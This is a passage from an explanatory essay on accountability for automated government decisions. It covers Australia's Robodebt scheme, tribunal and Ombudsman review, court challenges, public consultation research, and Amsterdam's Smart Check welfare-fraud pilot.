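The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports that a public consultation on a framework for automated decision-making drew more than 40 submissions. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had tasked the Attorney-General with developing one. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes independent MP Kate Chaney telling parliament in September that the government had implemented neither proposal.

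Kate Chaney's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes the bill she introduced on 7 September. It would require agencies to be open about automation, have people oversee high-risk decisions with the power to override them, and give those affected a right to fast review. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) lists no progress after that day.

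In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) tells officials that software needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an act. It also warns that Senate committees will ask whether a bill automates discretionary decisions, or applies fixed criteria where each case needs a decision on its merits. These checks apply to new bills, and parliament can pass a bill that fails them.

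Authority to use a computer is also easy to obtain. OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the national information commissioner's office, found provisions granting it in 64 statutes. The social security provision dates from 2001 and covers any decision an officer may make under that law. It could not make Robodebt lawful, because permission to use a program does not include permission to apply a different income test from the one in the statute.

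Australia's freedom of information law requires agencies to publish how they make decisions that affect people, and the same review provides rare evidence on whether they comply. In October 2025 the office searched the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, to see whether the public could find out if they did so.

| What the agency's published information disclosed | Agencies |
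|---|---|
| It uses automated decisions | 4 |
| It mentions them without confirming use | 9 |
| Nothing about them | 10 |

None of the 23 agencies had published a policy on automated decisions, and the four that disclosed their use of automation did not explain it clearly. The office found outside evidence that two others were probably automating decisions without disclosing it. The remaining 17 may have authority to automate decisions but not use it. The office did not ask them, so 4 out of 23 is not a compliance rate. Still, a claimant cannot challenge how software handled her case if she does not know it was used.

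A little-known provision of the information law also bars an agency from disadvantaging someone by applying an unpublished rule. This protection applies only if the person could lawfully have avoided the disadvantage by knowing about the rule. It might cover a case in Australia similar to Danielle Johnson's, because she could have avoided the problem by claiming a few days later.

From 10 December 2026, organisations must also describe in their privacy policies how they use personal information in significant automated decisions. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sought views on this duty in May. A claimant can learn from a privacy policy that an agency uses her earnings, but not which figure the agency used or why her payment stopped.

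Carney concludes that Australia has restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but has done little about the structural causes of harm. He notes that a key reason governments automate is to work more efficiently and restrain spending. Seeking a review takes a person time and does not remove that incentive.

The government has meanwhile proposed much broader automation in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people. According to iTnews, its bill would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, objected that automated decisions under the bill would be harder to review. *Robodebt encore?* (Weisenberger, 2026) reports that Parliament passed the bill in August amid denials about automation. A general rule like section 35a would forbid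 automating such judgements, but it too would be an ordinary statute, so a later act could make an exception.

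## Appeals, outside review, public participation and trials

Applying a legal rule to one claimant's case helps her, but later claimants benefit only if the agency then changes its method. During Robodebt, Australian tribunal members rejected income averaging in hundreds of cases, but the agency kept using it to calculate other people's debts.

### How the agency lost appeals and kept its method

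Someone who disputed a Robodebt first had to ask for a review by another official at the agency. They could then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which looked at all the evidence afresh and could replace the agency's decision with its own. The tribunal's first tier heard these cases in private and did not publish its rulings. Either side could appeal to a second tier, which would have made the case public.

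In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal's first tier, ruled that raising debts by averaging was unlawful. He ruled the same way four more times that year. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the royal commission counted 431 rulings, going back to 2016, in which the tribunal was not satisfied that an averaged debt was accurate. The commission found that the tribunal accepted averaging in another 114 rulings without considering the relevant law.

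The Department of Human Services disagreed with Carney and could have appealed. Instead it complied with each ruling only in the individual case, by obtaining other evidence of the person's income, and otherwise ignored the reasoning. The law required officials to have due regard to relevant tribunal decisions, according to the royal commission's overview of the scheme in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). An agreement with the Department of Social Services also required Human Services to refer rulings like these to Social Services, which would consider an appeal. Because nobody published the rulings, claimants and their lawyers could not easily see how many there were. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran Human Services' internal reviews, admitted she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

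Settling cases one at a time cost the agency little. The 545 rulings amount to about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. If an agency wrongly claims A$4,070 from each of 100,000 people and one in 800 wins an appeal, cancelling those 125 debts costs it about A$500,000. It can still pursue the other A$406 million.

In September 2017 Carney learned that the government would not renew his appointment. The royal commission found too little evidence to infer that this decision was meant to prevent scrutiny. Once his appointment ended, Carney was free to criticise the scheme in public, and in 2018 he published an article on why averaging was unlawful. The article and another tribunal ruling led the Department of Social Services to consult a law firm, which agreed with him in draft advice in August 2018. The department never asked for a final version and did not act on the draft.

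### How few people appeal

Services Australia, which now runs Centrelink, processed about 3.7 million claims in 2023–24. The tribunal's first tier received 8,740 social security cases that year, or about one for every 420 claims. The ratio is only a rough guide because some cases concern debts or cancelled payments. These figures come from the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*. Services Australia does not publish how many people ask for an internal review or how those reviews turn out, so outsiders cannot tell how many people give up at that stage.

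Appealing also takes time. Services Australia aims to finish 70 percent of internal reviews within 49 days, but no law sets a deadline. The median first-tier tribunal case took 15 weeks in 2023–24. Someone who waited 49 days for an internal review, appealed the day she lost it, and had a tribunal case of median length would have waited 22 weeks in total.

A low appeal rate could mean that most decisions are right or that most people cannot face an appeal. The share of decisions the tribunal changes is a better sign of a faulty rule. It rose from 26 percent of benefit payment cases in 2022–23 to 49 percent the next year, when the tribunal decided a number of cases about "income apportionment". This older practice spread the income on a payslip evenly over the days it covered when those days fell in more than one benefit fortnight. A rise that sharp should prompt an agency to look for a common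 cause.

The Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal in October 2024. It must publish rulings, including first-tier ones, that involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for policy. This makes it harder for an agency to lose repeatedly in secret, but the agency may still refuse to apply the reasoning to other people. In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on how the Department of Social Services was recalculating apportioned debts. In October the department announced that it would review those debts using its own interpretation of the law, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024). The announcement at least allowed others to contest that interpretation.

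The government can also ask parliament to change the law afterwards. The Australian Greens, a rival party, criticise a later bill that retrospectively legalised the collection of more than A$4 billion in welfare debts (in their statement *Robodebt architects get away scot-free; dodgy welfare compliance and debt recovery continues*).

Published rulings also leave out cases that settle. The Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four large agencies and found that they could do more to learn from tribunal cases, particularly those that ended without a ruling. Some agencies left the cases mainly to their in-house lawyers. The Ombudsman recommended that senior managers get quarterly reports on trends in tribunal cases, including settlements. Under Robodebt, such reports would have shown managers hundreds of losses on the same point.

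### Who can obtain documents, publish them and stop a system

The Ombudsman had investigated Robodebt in 2017, with poor results. The Department of Human Services had paused the online system that January after heavy criticism. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion that allowed income averaging "as a last resort", but withheld its lawyers' 2014 advice against the practice. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed it over but falsely claimed that the scheme had since changed to let people correct their income details. That feature had been part of the plan from the start.

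The Ombudsman decided not to question Robodebt's legal basis. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, his April 2017 report concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law, and the online system then resumed. Ministers cited the report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful, so the investigation made Robodebt harder to challenge. In 2018 the Ombudsman raised the legal question again, but Human Services persuaded him to leave it out of his next report.

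An investigator who relies on an agency's account of its own documents can easily miss the important one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme proposed a legal duty for agency heads and staff to help the Ombudsman, and the same power to obtain information that the Auditor-General already had. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the Royal Commission's recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. But an Ombudsman can still only recommend changes. The aged care department, for example, merely "noted" the advice to restore assessors' override.

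Auditors also publish findings and make recommendations without having to wait for a complaint. The UK's National Audit Office used HMRC's records to show how many eligible families had lost child benefit, but HMRC had restarted the programme by the time the report came out. In Rotterdam, auditors examined the city's risk model while it was in use, and the city then paused it.

A court can do more, if a case gets that far. *Justice for Robodebt* (Greggery, 2023), a lecture by one of the barristers who assisted the royal commission, credits two legal challenges in 2019 with ending the scheme after nearly everything else had failed. Victoria Legal Aid brought the first for a woman named Masterton. In March government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish her debt, because she had not earned a steady income. Rather than defend its method before a judge, the department recalculated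 her debt from other evidence, as it had done after the tribunal rulings. It found that she owed nothing and hoped that the case would end.

The government's lawyers had also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government settled the second case, Amato, but the settlement included a Federal Court declaration that averaged income could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Unlike a cancelled debt, the declaration rested on a stated reason that applied to hundreds of thousands of other people.

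In some countries, a campaign group can sue without first finding a claimant who received a wrong decision. *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned* (Vervloesem, 2020) describes a case against SyRI, a Dutch system that had combined government databases since 2014 to find "unlikely citizen profiles" for fraud investigators. The government had kept SyRI's method secret, so the people it flagged could hardly have known enough to appeal. Civil rights groups challenged the whole system in court and won.

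Courts are slower and costlier than tribunals, and governments can often withhold legal advice from the other side. The royal commission could compel witnesses to testify and obtained more than 958,000 documents, but it began in August 2022, almost three years after the government had stopped relying on averaging alone. Crikey argues that the Administrative Review Council, which monitored how agencies applied administrative law, could have warned of the problem if an earlier government had not abolished it. It might have, but only if it had learned about the unpublished rulings. The government has since revived the council, whose first-tier figures come from a new inquiry into whether social security appeals work.

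### What happens to public input

All these institutions act after an agency has built its system. Many agencies now consult the public earlier, through meetings, hearings and advisory groups. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) ask why this consultation so seldom changes what the agency does. They use Scott's idea of legibility to argue that agencies make public input legible the same way they make people legible. An agency can count meetings, list concerns about data security and record that it held a hearing, but it has no category for the objection that the system should not exist.

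Pandey and Saxena call this the "legibility trap" and expect it wherever three conditions hold: the agency can account only for what it has documented, it sets the categories before it consults anyone, and the strongest objections do not fit those categories. Better record-keeping would then make no difference, because the agency would only fill in the same categories more carefully.

They tested the idea on 22 documents from three American cases, only one of which concerns social services. In each document they examined whether community members spoke in their own words, the terms used for their contribution, the reasons given for the decision, and where the members' views appeared. They also looked for objections that people had made elsewhere but were missing from the official text. Both researchers coded all the documents and settled their differences by discussion.

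The first case is Allegheny County's child-welfare model, whose wrong scores workers often resisted. A county document states that "community engagement has been a priority" and counts six project meetings. A separate evaluation's list of participants includes caseworkers, service providers, charitable foundations and a judge, but no families whose records the model used. Presenters assured people that the county would collect no new data. In other research, affected families had objected to treating poverty as a sign of risk to a child, but none of the county's documents presents that objection as one to accept or reject.

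In Detroit, the police signed a facial recognition contract in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. At a council meeting in September 2020, the campaigner Tawana Petty said the city was using a racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A council member who supported the contract replied that crime victims wanted the police to have every possible tool, and the council extended it. In 2021 the council began to require a public hearing and a vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology. But the police can skip the vote in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves.

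Oakland, in California, is a partial exception. Its council may approve surveillance technology only after considering advice from a Privacy Advisory Commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. Pandey and Saxena identify four conditions behind this:

- The law allowed a binding refusal before any particular consultation began.
- The reviewing body was independent of the police.
- The city had to justify the technology, so residents did not have to prove it harmful.
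- The police had to report on its use every year.

Even so, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of failing to give the commission documents it had asked for. The commission had nine volunteers and no full-time staff to pursue the documents.

Documents are good evidence of what an agency chose to write down, but weaker evidence of what people said in a meeting or why officials made a decision. For example, a manager may drop a feature after a complaint without recording the reason. The Detroit testimony also comes from a local radio station's report, which cannot show what the council's minutes left out. Because Oakland met all four conditions at once, the study cannot show which of them mattered.

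The study also leaves open whose objections should prevail. Pandey and Saxena read the Detroit council member's answer as reducing Petty's criticism to a preference that others could outweigh. But crime victims are residents too, and a council that refused every technology somebody opposed would be ignoring them. It is more useful to find that an agency did not record an objection than to assume the agency should have accepted it.

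They add that a single case could disprove their theory, if well-designed participation produced real accountability over a public AI system already in use without outside legal authority. Amsterdam comes close to being such a case.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Applicants for social assistance in Amsterdam must show that they qualify, and staff send doubtful applications to investigators. The city spent three years developing a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to select those applications. According to the city's public description, *Researchworthiness* in the Algorithm Register, the model used 15 pieces of data on subjects such as income, assets, housing and earlier benefits. It could show staff which data had led it to flag an application. One employee then decided whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third decided whether to pay.

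The city had trained the model on past investigations and knew that these might be biased. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that early versions unfairly selected migrants and men, and that the city tried to correct this by reweighting the data, which makes some past cases count more than others in training.

Suppose the files contain 100 migrants, of whom investigators marked 40 as suspicious, and 100 other people, of whom they marked 20. To give both groups the overall rate of 30 percent, an analyst can count each suspicious migrant as 0.75 of a case and each suspicious person in the other group as 1.5 cases. Each unsuspicious migrant then counts as about 1.17 cases and each unsuspicious person in the other group as 0.875, so both groups have 30 suspicious cases and 70 unsuspicious ones. The model can no longer learn from these data that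 migrants are riskier. But the analyst still does not know which of the 40 suspicions were mistaken, and equalising the rates for one trait does not ensure fairness on another.

At the end of 2021 the developers presented the model to the Participatieraad, a council of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on benefits. According to an account on openresearch.amsterdam, the council replied in March 2022 that they should stop. It thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of fraud, and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. It also objected to the lack of democratic control over the city's algorithms.

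The developers removed variables that might discriminate, took more care over personal data, and carried on. They acted on the objections that a programmer could address, which fits Pandey and Saxena's theory well. But the city also published the advice to stop, so in this case the official record preserved the strongest objection.

The city tried the model on real applications from April 2023. Before the pilot, the city's analysis had found that the model treated people more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive trait. The pilot did not confirm this. Some bias remained, including against women, according to Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (2025). The Digital Speaker also reports that the model now selected too many Dutch nationals.

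Accounts of the results differ. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The Pulitzer Center, which published a joint investigation by three newsrooms, reports that the city found the system neither fair nor effective enough. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes how outsiders could investigate because the city handed over its code and documents as soon as a reporter asked. By contrast, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* says Cnaf had told the same journalists that it had never audited its model for bias.

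In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher who had monitored the project, advised the city to end it because the benefit did not justify the risk of automating unequal treatment. The alderman responsible, Groot Wassink, stopped it that month. He had set the condition that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and the city could not be certain of that. The city council confirmed his decision in April 2024.

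The claimants' council got the outcome it wanted, but only 20 months later and after a pilot it had opposed. Its advice was not binding, so the case does not disprove Pandey and Saxena's theory. Stopping also had a drawback. The city went back to letting staff choose whom to investigate, although its own earlier analysis had found them less even-handed than the model and the inconclusive test did not show that they were fairer.

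Robodebt also had a pilot, in 2015, and only about 40 percent of the people contacted got in touch with the department. That should have warned officials that most people would have their income averaged by default. The government launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilot, and by late January 2017, 76 percent of the people who had gone through it had a debt based on averaging. Amsterdam's pilot had a condition the model could fail and somebody willing to stop it, whereas Robodebt's officials had promised the government savings that depended on going ahead.

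### Four tests for a way to object

The table compares these routes by who can point out that a rule does not fit, who must respond, whether the person keeps their money in the meantime, and whether the rule itself can change.

| Route | Who can raise the problem | Who must answer | Is the money safe meanwhile? | Can it change or stop the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian tribunal | The person affected | The agency, in that case | Not reliably | No, only the decision |
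| Ombudsman | Anyone who complains, or the Ombudsman | The agency | Only if the agency agrees | Can only recommend it |
| Auditor | The auditor | The agency | Only if the agency agrees | Can only recommend it |
| Court | The person affected, sometimes a campaign group | The government | If a judge orders it | Yes |
| Amsterdam's claimants' council | Its members | The city, which could decline the advice | Not its role | No |
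| Oakland's ordinance | The privacy commission | The city council | Not a benefits system | Yes, before the city buys |
| Amsterdam's pilot | Staff, outside experts and politicians | The alderman and city council | Checks could delay a first payment | Yes |

In principle, courts offer the strongest protection. The Arkansas judge protected the claimants' care hours while their case continued and later blocked the method for everyone. But few people can get a lawyer for a case that may last years. The Inspector-General of Aged Care raises a related objection to complaints procedures. She argues that older people may be too frail or traumatised to use one, and that a system based on rights should not wait for them to complain after the harm is done.

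Pilots avoid that burden because the agency looks for the errors itself. They can find patterns in groups, such as too many flags for women, but will probably miss a problem that affects one applicant in 5,000. An appeal can reveal such a problem, but an agency that treats each appeal as a private dispute will not learn that the same problem affects others. Pilots and appeals can therefore complement each other if someone with authority over the rule receives the results of both.

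An agency can promise to pause debt collection during an appeal and still fail to do so. The royal commission recommended that Services Australia stop collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows collection. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2022) quotes an advocate whose client, a disabled woman with a brain injury, had gone to the tribunal. Her record noted that collection should pause, but she kept getting calls demanding repayment. Officials first suggested that the calls were a scam. They later admitted that a computer was making them and that staff could at most reduce the amount she had to repay.
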